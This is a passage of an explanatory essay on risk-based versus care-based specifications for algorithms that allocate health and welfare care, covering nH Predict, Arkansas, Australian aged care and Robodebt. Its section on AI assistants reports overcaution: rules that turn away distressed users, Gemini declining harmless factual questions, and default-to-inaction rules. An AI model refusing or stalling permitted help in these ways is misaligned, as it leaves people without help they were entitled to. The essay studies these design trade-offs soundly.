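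According to a lawsuit filed in November 2023, UnitedHealth used the estimates as limits. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry, summarises the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Lokken was a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites reporting by the health news site STAT that naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the projected days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, although a target for the average of many stays would leave more room for individual patients.

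UnitedHealth rejects this account. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports the company's position that medical directors, not AI, make the decisions. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but denies the central allegations about the tool.

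### Where the litigation stands

No court has yet decided who is right. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that nH Predict denied anyone care. The judge also excused the patients from completing Medicare's four-stage appeals process. The patients had alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case could reach a court.

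The surviving claims depend on a statement in the insurance documents that the company's "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about coverage. In March 2026, the court's *Order* (2026) on the disclosure of evidence left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how an internal AI review board supervised it, but not the source code, the data or the rules behind the estimates. The case may therefore establish who made the decisions but not whether the estimates matched what patients needed. Even if the patients win, the judgment might mean only that a doctor, rather than the tool, should have made the same decision.

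The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone in their position, with the case expected to be ready for trial in about December 2027. The trial may come later, because at a hearing in September the court extended an earlier deadline by a month and asked both sides to propose changes to the others. The patients argue in the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that the use of nH Predict caused them to overpay for their insurance. The court has let UnitedHealth add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally refuse damages that would in effect change a price filed with a regulator.

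### How many denials are wrong?

News stories and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". The figure comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of denials were overturned on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Of every 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980, and patients with the strongest cases may be the most likely to appeal, so the figure is very weak evidence of the tool's overall accuracy.

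Better evidence comes from a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Prior authorisation is the requirement to get an insurer's approval before it will pay for treatment. The report covers requests for nursing home admission in June 2024 at 19 insurers that together had about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians in long-term care, the insurers refused 12% of requests, with rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients or their doctors appealed 18% of refusals, and the insurers reversed 95% of the refusals that were appealed.

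So of every 1,000 refusals, 180 led to an appeal and 171 of those appeals succeeded. If every reversal corrected a mistake, the share of wrong refusals is between 17% (only those 171) and 99% (those 171 and all 820 that nobody appealed). An insurer could narrow this range by asking independent doctors to review a random sample of the 820.

The reversals may have less damning explanations. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* raises the possibility that insurers give way to avoid an independent review. Some insurers may receive better paperwork on appeal. But if insurers do not think most of their refusals are worth defending, a patient too ill to appeal has lost care for no good reason.

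naviHealth does somewhat worse than others in these figures. It processed half of all requests and refused 14%, according to the American Hospital Association, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves and 9% at other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's refusals on appeal. The comparison does not adjust for differences between patients, and it concerns admission to a nursing home, whereas the argument about nH Predict is mainly over when a stay should end.

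*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), an earlier report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to the American Hospital Association (2024), the report accused the three largest insurers of using prior authorisation to increase their profits by targeting expensive stays. Hospitals also have a financial interest in this dispute, since they want to discharge patients quickly and be paid. UnitedHealth had been using nH Predict since July 2019, so the rise is consistent with the patients' account. But the pandemic disrupted hospitals and insurers in those years, and the figures cannot isolate the effect of one tool.

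In February 2024, Medicare's managers issued guidance that lets an insurer use software to predict the length of a stay, but the insurer must consider the individual patient's condition and may not end the stay on the basis of the prediction alone. This is close to what a care ethicist would ask for, although an insurer could comply by having a doctor sign whatever the software suggests. UnitedHealth expects to cut its number of prior authorisations by 30% by the end of 2026, according to its *Third Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). That would prevent some refusals, but the cut covers all kinds of treatment and may do little for people in nursing homes.

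### Medicare's own use of AI

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has required prior authorisation for very few services. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, including skin substitutes for wounds, nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. The trial excludes emergency care.

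Refusing a treatment can be good for the patient. In 2002 Bruce Moseley and colleagues found that people with arthritic knees did no better after keyhole surgery than after a sham operation in which surgeons only made the cuts. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose about fortyfold between 2019 and 2024, to more than $10 billion, and worsening wounds are unlikely to explain an increase that large.

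The difficulty is that Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for measures of quality. A company that refuses a useless operation saves Medicare money and spares the patient a risk, but Medicare may save just as much when a company wrongly refuses a nerve stimulator to someone in severe pain. Averted cost doesn't show whether a refusal was right, just as predicted cost didn't show whether a patient was healthy or was sick and had received little care. Much therefore depends on how heavily the quality measures count and whether they detect wrongful refusals. A fair evaluation would check whether patients whose requests the companies refused were still in pain a few months later.

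### Predicting death to start a conversation

A third use of prediction involves death, an outcome that sounds even less caring than cost. Christopher Manz, Ravi Parikh and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used a model that estimates a cancer patient's chance of dying within 180 days. They used its estimates to prompt serious illness conversations, in which a clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness, what worries them and what matters most to them if time is short. Clinicians often put off these conversations until the patient is too ill to take part.

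The trial, published in 2020, included 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer practices. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which every practice eventually received the new system, but the researchers chose the order at random and added practices every four weeks. They could then compare practices that had the system with those still waiting for it, which separates its effect from any general change over time.

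Each week, clinicians received an email that showed how their number of conversations compared with their colleagues' and listed up to six patients with upcoming appointments and a predicted risk of at least 10%. On the day of a patient's appointment, the clinician got a text message reminding them to consider a conversation, unless they had opted out for that patient. The model did not send anything to patients or determine their treatment.

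Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation at 15.2% of visits with the system and 3.6% without it. Across all patients, the figures were 4.6% and 1.3%. These are large effects for a few messages, though about 85% of visits by high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation.

A 10% threshold means that a patient just above the line has a 90% chance of living for at least another six months. Under the threshold formula, 10% suits an organisation that considers a missed conversation nine times as bad as an unnecessary one. That seems reasonable, if anything too cautious, because asking a patient about their wishes takes some time and may upset them but doesn't deprive them of treatment. The same threshold would be indefensible for stopping treatment.

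Manz and colleagues followed the practices for a further 24 weeks and reported the results in 2023. High-risk patients were still about four times as likely to have a conversation. Among patients who died, 7.5% received chemotherapy or similar drugs in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% of those in the control period. Treatment so close to death seldom helps and often makes people feel worse. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.25 suggests a much bigger effect than the raw percentages do, and only 24 patients in the control period had received such treatment, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The study found no effect on how many patients entered hospice care, died in hospital or spent time in intensive care near the end of life.

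The researchers did not ask patients whether the conversations had helped or whether their treatment matched their wishes. In another trial, Rachelle Bernacki and colleagues (2019) trained cancer clinicians to hold such conversations, and about half as many of their patients had marked anxiety or depression 14 weeks later. But they found no improvement in the two outcomes they had chosen as most important: whether care matched patients' goals and how peaceful patients felt.

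The Pennsylvania trial also tested the forecast, the reminders and the comparison with colleagues together. Clinicians might have had as many conversations if they had drawn up their own lists of very ill patients and received the same text messages. For a hospital that already has the data, the model is at least a cheap way to make the list.

### How much does the target variable explain?

In Obermeyer's study, the target variable explains most of the result, since nothing else changed in the new models. A hospital could make its sickest patients better off by switching from predicting cost to predicting illness, even if no one there knew about care ethics.

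The other cases show the limits of that remedy. Suppose naviHealth replaced past lengths of stay with a better target, such as the number of days until a patient can walk safely. The forecasts would improve, but patients who recover slowly would still lose out if the insurer cut off payment at the average. To protect them, somebody would have to examine them before payment stopped and be able to extend the stay. In Pennsylvania the model predicted a risk and contained nothing about what patients wanted, but clinicians used it to decide which patients to ask about their wishes. An insurer could use the same forecast to decide which patients were not worth an expensive drug.

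An organisation's purpose also influences the target it picks. A payer worried about its budget will tend to predict cost, and it has excellent records of cost. An organisation that starts from patients' needs has more reason to ask whether those records measure need, but it still has to pick a variable and test it. Good intentions would not reveal the variable's flaws. Obermeyer and colleagues had to count chronic illnesses to find that Black patients had, on average, one more than white patients with the same score.

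## Can each framing be written as a specification?

Besides naming a target variable, a specification has to state what a system is for, what it may and must not do, and how its deployer will judge success. An engineer can't build anything from a general duty to limit risk or to care until somebody turns that duty into clauses, and doing so reveals gaps in the theory that nobody had noticed. Home care is a difficult test for both framings because most of the harm comes from help that people do not get, households need different things, and there is never enough money.

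### The Arkansas algorithm

Disabled people in Arkansas on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, could receive help each week with tasks such as eating and washing. For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours each person got. They commonly awarded up to 56 hours a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017), a legal research service. In January 2016, the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to decide instead. Assessors still questioned each person, but software used the answers to sort people into tiers. Everyone in a tier got the same number of hours, and nurses could not adjust the result.

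Seven recipients sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. They described going without food and staying in soiled clothing. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whom Colin Lecher interviewed for The Verge in 2018, went from 56 hours to 32. The programme served about 8,800 people, and nobody has shown how typical these cuts were. Officials said many people had gained hours, while recipients said the state could not produce figures on changes in either direction, according to the Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, an extract from Lecher's article.

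Some cuts were mistakes. Lecher reported that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because of the amputation. According to the AI Incident Database, small changes in the answers could produce very different results.

Even a version without errors would have measured people's needs only crudely. The method, called Resource Utilization Groups, sorts people by how much care similar people have used. Brant Fries of the University of Michigan and colleagues introduced the home-care version in a 2000 study, where the groups accounted for only about a third of the variation in the cost of people's care. Two people in the same group can therefore need very different amounts of help.

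The state said nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, but recipients replied that there was little evidence of this in Arkansas. Fries still defends using an algorithm to share out limited care, but he called the way Arkansas did it "really stupid". He recommends letting existing recipients keep their hours or reducing those hours gradually, and giving staff some room to adjust the results. He says Arkansas officials ignored this advice.

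The litigation did not determine how many hours a disabled person needs. In November 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven recipients and agreed that money could not make up for harms such as missed meals. In May 2018, the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the department had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court ordered information* confirms that he barred it from using the method for anyone until it had adopted a proper rule. The department passed an emergency rule and carried on. In April 2019, the state's Supreme Court held by five votes to two that this complied with Griffen's order, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

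Arkansas also could not go back to relying on nurses. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid told the state that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Arkansas later moved to a method that adds up the minutes of help a person needs for each task, but disputes continued. In 2023 the state settled another lawsuit for $460,000 and promised changes to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the charity that represented the recipients.

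### Two drafts for one tool

Suppose an agency has 20,000 hours of home care a week for 1,000 disabled adults, an average of 20 hours each. A nurse assesses each person, and a new tool recommends how many hours of care they should get. The table gives a specification for the tool in each framing. All the figures are invented.

| Clause | Risk-based draft | Care-based draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep serious physical harm from lack of care as low as the budget allows. | Help each person live at home in the way that matters to them. |
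| Target variable | The chance of a hospital admission within a year for a fall, pressure sore, dehydration or missed medicine, at each possible number of hours. | The time carers need for the tasks that the person and the nurse have agreed on. |
| Permitted actions | The tool sets hours between 0 and 56. It may not cut anyone's hours by more than 10% a year. | The tool gives an estimate. Only the nurse sets the hours, and she may not cut them without a visit. |
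| Unusual cases | A nurse sets the hours if fewer than 50 people in the training data resemble the person. | The nurse departs from the estimate whenever it does not fit, and records why. |
| Information and questions | The agency sends the person the result, the main reasons for it and instructions for appealing. | The nurse asks what a good week would look like, explains the estimate, and returns after four weeks to ask what is going wrong. |
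| Measure of success | The 1,000 people have no more than 40 such admissions a year. | After four weeks, the person has the agreed help, and a named employee is responsible for each unmet need. |
| Condition for stopping | The agency suspends the tool after more than 15 such admissions in three months. | The agency suspends the tool if a panel of recipients and care workers finds that it is causing needs to go unmet. |

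The purposes already lead to different decisions about a woman who is safe but has not left her flat since the spring. The risk-based draft gives her no claim to more hours, but under the care-based draft her isolation may be the most important fact about her.

The risk-based target is hard to predict because it depends on the treatment effect of each extra hour, and the agency's old records will be misleading. People who get 50 hours a week are generally more ill than people who get ten, so they go into hospital more often, and in a model fitted naively to the records, care would appear to cause falls. The agency could avoid this mistake by choosing at random who gets extra hours first when its budget grows. Timing tasks is easier, but somebody has to decide which tasks count. Every list will include getting a man out of bed, but it may leave out taking him to a friend's birthday.

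The 10% limit turns Fries's advice about gradual change into a rule that software can follow. A reduction like Dobbs's, from 56 hours to 32, would take more than five years (56 × 0.9⁵ is about 33), which gives the agency time to notice any harm. But the limit also leaves hours with people who no longer need them while new applicants wait.

The nurses would have more work under the care-based draft. If each four-week visit takes two hours including travel, 1,000 visits take 2,000 hours, slightly more than one full-time nurse can work in a year. The agency pays for over a million hours of care a year, so asking people whether the help is working would cost very little by comparison.

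### How the drafts hold up

Being able to count hospital admissions gives the risk-based draft less of an advantage than it seems to, because small numbers fluctuate. If the tool performs exactly to standard, the agency should expect ten admissions every three months. If these occur independently, chance alone will produce more than 15 in about 5% of quarters, so an agency with an acceptable tool would have about an 18% chance of having to suspend it within a year (1 − 0.951⁴). If the true rate rose by half, to 15 a quarter, the agency would still be more likely than not to miss the increase in any one quarter. The clause is therefore only loosely testable for a programme of this size, though longer periods or a larger population would help.

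Designers have a method for deriving testable requirements from phrases like "the way that matters to them". *Algorithms and values in justice and security* (Hayes, van de Poel and Steen, 2020) describes this method, value-sensitive design, in which designers investigate the values at stake, derive norms from them, and turn the norms into requirements. Dignity, for example, implies that nobody should have to stay in soiled clothing, and the requirement might be that a carer arrives within an hour of a call. Anyone with the call log can check this. Some of the value is lost at each step, however, since an agency could meet the requirement by sending a different, brusque stranger every time.

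The risk-based draft covers help that people do not get, but only if its absence puts them in hospital. Most of the harms the Arkansas recipients described, such as hunger, soiled clothing and isolation, might never lead to a hospital stay. An agency can add outcomes like these to the list if it finds a way to record them, whereas the care-based draft covers them from the start. Neither draft helps a disabled person who has never applied, although Tronto's principle of attentiveness would require the agency to look for such people.

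The rule about unusual cases would have missed the amputee in Arkansas. Because "no foot problems" was entered on the form, this person looked much like thousands of others, and a check for rare combinations of answers would have found nothing odd. Software can't detect an unusual situation if the answers it receives are ordinary. Whoever visited could see the problem, and under the care-based draft could have acted on it.

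In Australia, staff can see such problems but cannot act on them. Since November 2025, an algorithm in the country's Integrated Assessment Tool has determined the level of government-funded support that older people receive at home. Assessors cannot change the classification even if they think it is wrong, as Liao explains in a guide for families. Early official guidance had promised that they could. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that the tool combines 11 assessments, each with its own errors, and that no studies show how well the result predicts the services people use or what happens to them. The department replies that money is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently.

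In October 2026, Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and it recommended a law letting staff replace clinically inappropriate results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The investigation did not establish how often the results were wrong, so it is evidence that a safeguard was missing, not that the formula was bad. A parliamentary committee also called for an override in November, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026).

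Banning overrides also tempts assessors to adjust the answers until the result looks right. The Australian department now lets assessors reopen an assessment and amend the answers, but not override the result. Sector experts call this a "workaround" in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Editing is useful for correcting real errors, but adjusting answers to get a particular result makes the records less accurate, along with any future model that learns from them. An open override, with a written reason, would preserve the original answers.

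Managers can game the risk-based draft by moving the frailest people into nursing homes, where their falls no longer count against the programme. They can game the care-based draft by making one employee responsible for 400 unmet needs. Recipients who fear a cut may also tell the nurse everything is fine, or exaggerate their difficulties to get more hours.

A requirement for human approval is especially easy to meet without achieving anything. Australia's disability insurance agency, the NDIA, promises in *a new way of planning* that people's support plans will always be approved by trained staff. An internal briefing seen by Guardian Australia described a system in which a computer would generate the plans and staff would have no discretion to amend them. Both statements can be true, and a tester who checked only for a human signature would pass the system.

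The risk-based draft has an advantage under a fixed budget because it can settle every competing claim with the same comparison, though that comparison counts only the harms in its target variable. Suppose moving five weekly hours from one man to another raises the first man's chance of admission from 2% to 2.5% and lowers the second man's from 12% to 9%. The draft supports the move because the second man's risk falls by more than the first man's rises.

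The care-based draft has no such rule. If nurses and recipients agree on plans that add up to 23,000 hours, the agency is 3,000 short. It could cut every plan by 13%, but then someone who needs 56 hours loses seven, perhaps a whole day's help, while someone who needs four loses half an hour. Or nurses may learn to expect the shortage and talk people into asking for less, which would ration care without anyone having to justify it.

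### A case that each draft gets wrong

Nadia, an invented example, is paralysed from the chest down. Her 68-year-old mother lifts her, washes her and turns her at night, and Nadia has not been in hospital for six years. The tool correctly predicts a very low chance of admission and gives her eight hours a week. The agency meets every clause of the risk-based draft. But her mother's back is failing, and Nadia spends most of the day in bed although she would like a job. The score is low because of her mother's unpaid work, yet the agency treats it as a reason not to help. Kittay makes this complaint about theories that leave out carers. Adding a few more medical outcomes to the target variable would not address it.

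George is 81 and has early dementia. He tells the nurse that he manages well and only wants help with the shopping. She respects his wishes and gives him three hours. Four weeks later he has the agreed help and is pleased with it, so he counts as a success under the care-based draft. But he has forgotten two recent falls and stopped taking his heart medicine. Hospital and pharmacy records show both, and under the risk-based draft he would have received far more help.

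Each draft improves by borrowing from the other. A care ethicist would rightly object that a competent nurse would have checked the records, but nothing in the care draft required her to, and people write specifications partly for days when the nurse is busy. Defenders of the risk-based view could likewise add the mother's health to their model once somebody had told them about Nadia.

### Existing methods for writing care into a design

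Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, adapted value-sensitive design to care robots in 2013. Designers who use her method describe the setting, the care practice, the people involved and the type of robot. They then ask how the practice puts Tronto's values of attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness into effect, and whether the robot would change this. In one of her examples, an autonomous robot could lift a patient alone, whereas an exoskeleton would let a nurse do it without hurting her back and keep her close enough to notice that he is frightened. Designers who applied the method to home care would see that an assessment visit is also human contact for someone who sees few people. An agency that replaced visits with a telephone questionnaire would need to take the loss of that contact into account.

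In 2004, the Dutch political theorist Selma Sevenhuijsen published Trace, a method for analysing policy documents. An analyst first traces the assumptions in a text, such as how it defines the problem and which people it treats as independent. The analyst then evaluates those assumptions by the standards of care ethics, rewrites the framework and works out what the new version would require in practice. In Arkansas, an analyst could have questioned why officials called the state's new method of assigning hours "objective". Applying one rule to everyone made the decisions more consistent, but the number of hours for each tier was still a political choice. Trace could improve a purpose clause, but it doesn't provide a way to calculate anyone's hours.

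Asaro's proposals come closest to a procedure for AI. For the data, he wants designers to work with people who know the field and can recognise what a dataset leaves out. For the model, he asks them to consider what is lost when they put things into categories. In one example, police must decide whether a used bicycle was worth more than $1,000, and the database does not record their uncertainty. For the implementation, designers should make sure users understand the system's limits, and should take some responsibility for how people use it. This would have helped with the question about feet. Asaro leaves much of the detail, including how best to choose categories, to further research.

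There is little evidence that any of these methods has changed a deployed system. Van Wynsberghe mostly evaluates existing robots or imagines new ones, Sevenhuijsen and her colleagues have mainly analysed policies that governments had already written, and Asaro reinterprets two Chicago programmes after the fact. The closest to a practical test comes from general value-sensitive design. In 2018 Haiyi Zhu and colleagues described building a tool to help volunteer groups on Wikipedia recruit new members. They consulted editors during the design and then tried the tool with real groups. Their work shows that people's values can shape working software when developers ask about them early. But the stakes were low, because a bad recommendation wastes only a few minutes, and nobody had to divide a budget.

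### Assistants and users in distress

Makers of general-purpose AI assistants face the same problem when they draft rules for responding to users in distress. If a rule is too cautious, the assistant turns away a lonely person who wanted to talk, but if it is too permissive, the assistant could contribute to a death.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and is used to train them, relies mainly on the model's judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to give weight to users' long-term wellbeing and, if someone relies on it for emotional support, to show that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The company avoids rules such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, because a model that follows such a rule even when it doesn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting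 itself from blame than about meeting the person's needs. A care ethicist could make the same criticism of a benefit office that refers every upset claimant to a helpline.

The constitution also says Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the business that deploys it has instructed. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help, but only if there are no signs of danger. To judge an ambiguous request, Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the best policy for the whole group, given how likely and how severe the harm is. This is risk-based reasoning, with the usual weakness that the best response on average may be wrong for the person actually writing.

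OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, relies more on ranking instructions by authority. In October 2025, the company extended its rule against encouraging self-harm to cover delusions and mania. It also added a rule against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, which neither developers nor users can override. Principles for teenagers, added in December 2025, put safety first even when it conflicts with other goals. If two rules at the highest level of authority conflict, the model should default to inaction. That is sensible when someone asks for help building something dangerous, but silence can do harm when a user may be suicidal. The Model Spec limits this problem with a separate instruction to help such users feel heard and encourage them to seek support.

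Both companies have tested such conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. When clinicians judged whether individual responses were desirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Some of the uncertainty is therefore about the standard itself, and a more precise test could remove it only by favoring some clinicians' judgments over others.

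In results Anthropic published in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm. In longer simulated conversations, it did so 86% of the time, compared with 56% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Opus 4.5 had to continue real conversations that older models had handled badly, it responded appropriately 70% of the time. Recognising danger in one message is mostly a matter of classification. In a long conversation, the assistant also has to detect how the person is changing and respond to that, which is closer to what Tronto means by responsiveness.

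An independent test found a similar gap between clear and unclear cases. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) had clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then asked each of three chatbots every question 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered all the very-low-risk questions and none of the very-high-risk ones, but did not distinguish well among the levels in between. Google's Gemini often declined even basic factual questions, so it also withheld harmless information.

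The companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are out of date, but the choice of what to measure matters more. These tests compare a response with what experts or the company consider appropriate, and do not check whether users were better off a week later.

### Care for the purpose, risk for the limits

The cases of Nadia and George suggest a specification that combines the two drafts. It would take its purpose, the nurse's questions and the return visit from the care-based draft. From the risk-based draft it would take the limit on cuts, the monitoring of admissions and an alert when a person's records contain signs of danger that the person has not mentioned. The nurse would learn about George's falls before agreeing to three hours, and would hear about Nadia's mother even if no model had predicted harm.

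The agency would also have to set aside part of the budget for cases the tool gets wrong. The tool could distribute 19,000 hours, leaving 1,000 for nurses to award with a written reason each time. If the average addition were ten hours, the reserve would cover 100 people, or one in ten. This would give nurses discretion without letting them exceed the budget, and their reasons would show the developers what the tool keeps missing. Fries's advice to Arkansas was broadly similar.

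A caring purpose can have little effect if the other clauses don't support it. Australia's home-care programme is meant to help older people stay in their homes with dignity, but the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) argues that some of its features, including flaws in the assessment tool, may be undermining that aim. Staff will concentrate on the clauses that somebody measures. So the four-week visit in the combined draft needs a deadline and a budget as much as the limit on admissions does.

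The design's weakest point is that it does not say who decides when care and risk conflict. Suppose George, on a good day, understands that he might fall and still wants to walk alone to a café every morning. The danger is mainly to himself, so he should decide, and the nurse's job is to make the walk safer. If he insists that a single carer lift him, he could injure her back too, so her employer must be able to refuse. If he wants ten more hours and the reserve is empty, neither he nor his nurse can decide fairly, because they will not meet the person who would lose those hours. A public body should set the order of priority in advance, preferably after consulting recipients and care workers, and publish it.

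If the specification leaves these questions open, whoever controls the money or the software will probably answer them. In Arkansas, federal officials ruled out nurses' discretion. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the Australian government decided to remove assessors' power to override the tool in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. The timing does not prove that the aim was to save money. Internal notes released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing in *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) state that classification decisions must follow methods set out in the rules, so an assessor who sees a mistake has no authority to correct the result. Anthropic and OpenAI likewise write the priorities for their own assistants, and a distressed user has no say in them.

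## Who checks the system, and who can stop it

When a judge barred Arkansas from using its home-care algorithm, officials passed an emergency rule and kept using it. Someone who finds a fault in a system often has no power to stop it. On the risk-based view, trained people test a system against a list of possible harms, supervise it in use and report what goes wrong. On the care-based view, staff also keep in touch with the people affected, who can get mistakes corrected and have a say in whether the organisation uses the system at all. Benefit checks are a good test of both views, because inquiries and journalists have established what officials knew and when.

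### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can supervise them effectively. A supervisor must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. The system must also have a stop button or something similar. The article warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. Deployers must assign supervision to people with the necessary training and authority.

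Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and insurers that price health cover, to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, and what specific harms those people might suffer. They must also plan the human oversight and decide what to do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator. The Act's preamble suggests consulting representatives of the people affected, but Article 27 does not require it. Neither article applies before December 2027, and nor do the other high-risk duties.

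A supervisor under Article 14 can reject an output or halt the software. But the article gives no new power to a caseworker who thinks the whole project is a mistake, because management decides what the system is for. Article 27 addresses the system's purpose earlier, through an assessment before it is used, but the deployer carries out that assessment and will assess only the harms it thinks of.

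### Oversight through contact

A benefit office run on Tronto's principles would give claimants a named person to call who could correct an obvious mistake without waiting for an appeal. But claimants may not want more contact with the officials they already have. In a Dutch thesis by Kersing (2026), a welfare recipient called Ceylan describes case managers as "control freaks". Ceylan's first demand is complete access to the municipality's data on each citizen, including files and notes.

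Appeals can also reveal faults that affect many people. *Rethinking Judicial Review of High Volume Agency Adjudication*, which builds on a study of American disability benefits, argues that courts can use the cases before them to identify entrenched problems and press agencies to fix them. This works only if somebody notices what the cases have in common and if the agency has to respond.

### Robodebt

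From 2015 to 2019, Australia's welfare agency reclaimed benefits with an automated method that became known as Robodebt and used no machine learning. The agency compared the tax office's record of a person's annual earnings with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain the difference, which often required payslips from years earlier, the software divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the average as what the person had earned every fortnight.

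Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reports no earnings. The software divides her annual earnings of A$26,000 by 26 and uses the result, A$1,000, as her income for every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates that the agency overpaid her by (1,000 − 150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight. It bills her for 13 × 425 = A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

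The Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It had plenty of warning, as did the Dutch tax authority in the childcare benefits affair.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, by January 2017 | Recipients complain, and volunteers collect their accounts on a website, #NotMyDebt. | Ministers defend the scheme. |
| Australia, early 2017 | Colleen Taylor, who works on the debts, tells senior managers that the agency is taking money people do not owe. | The agency keeps the method. |
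| Australia, from March 2017 | Terry Carney, a tribunal member, rules in several cases that averaging does not prove a debt. | The agency neither appeals nor stops averaging. |
| Netherlands, March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advises that it has wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. | Her superiors do not act on the advice. |
| Netherlands, August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports on 232 families and recommends compensation. | Most wait years for it. |

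In Australia, officials treated each complaint as a problem with one person's file. If someone found their old payslips, staff corrected that debt and went on averaging other people's earnings. The tribunal did not normally publish rulings made at Carney's level, so other recipients could not learn from them. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the agency recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case brought by another recipient, Deanna Amato.

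The formal checks failed too. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that officials had misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme.

An independent audit could have exposed the problem quickly. If even a fifth of the debts were wrong, a random sample of 30 would have contained no wrong debts only about once in 800 times (0.8³⁰ ≈ 0.0012). But the auditor would have had to compare the debts with people's payslips, because checking only whether the software had divided by 26 correctly would not have revealed any of the wrong debts.

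### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Nearly 35,000 parents in the Netherlands, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were wrongly accused of childcare benefit fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. One mother, identified as Leysner, told the journalist Melissa Heikkila that she had thought her tax bill was "a big mistake". Over the nine years the ordeal lasted, she suffered from depression and burnout and separated from her children's father.

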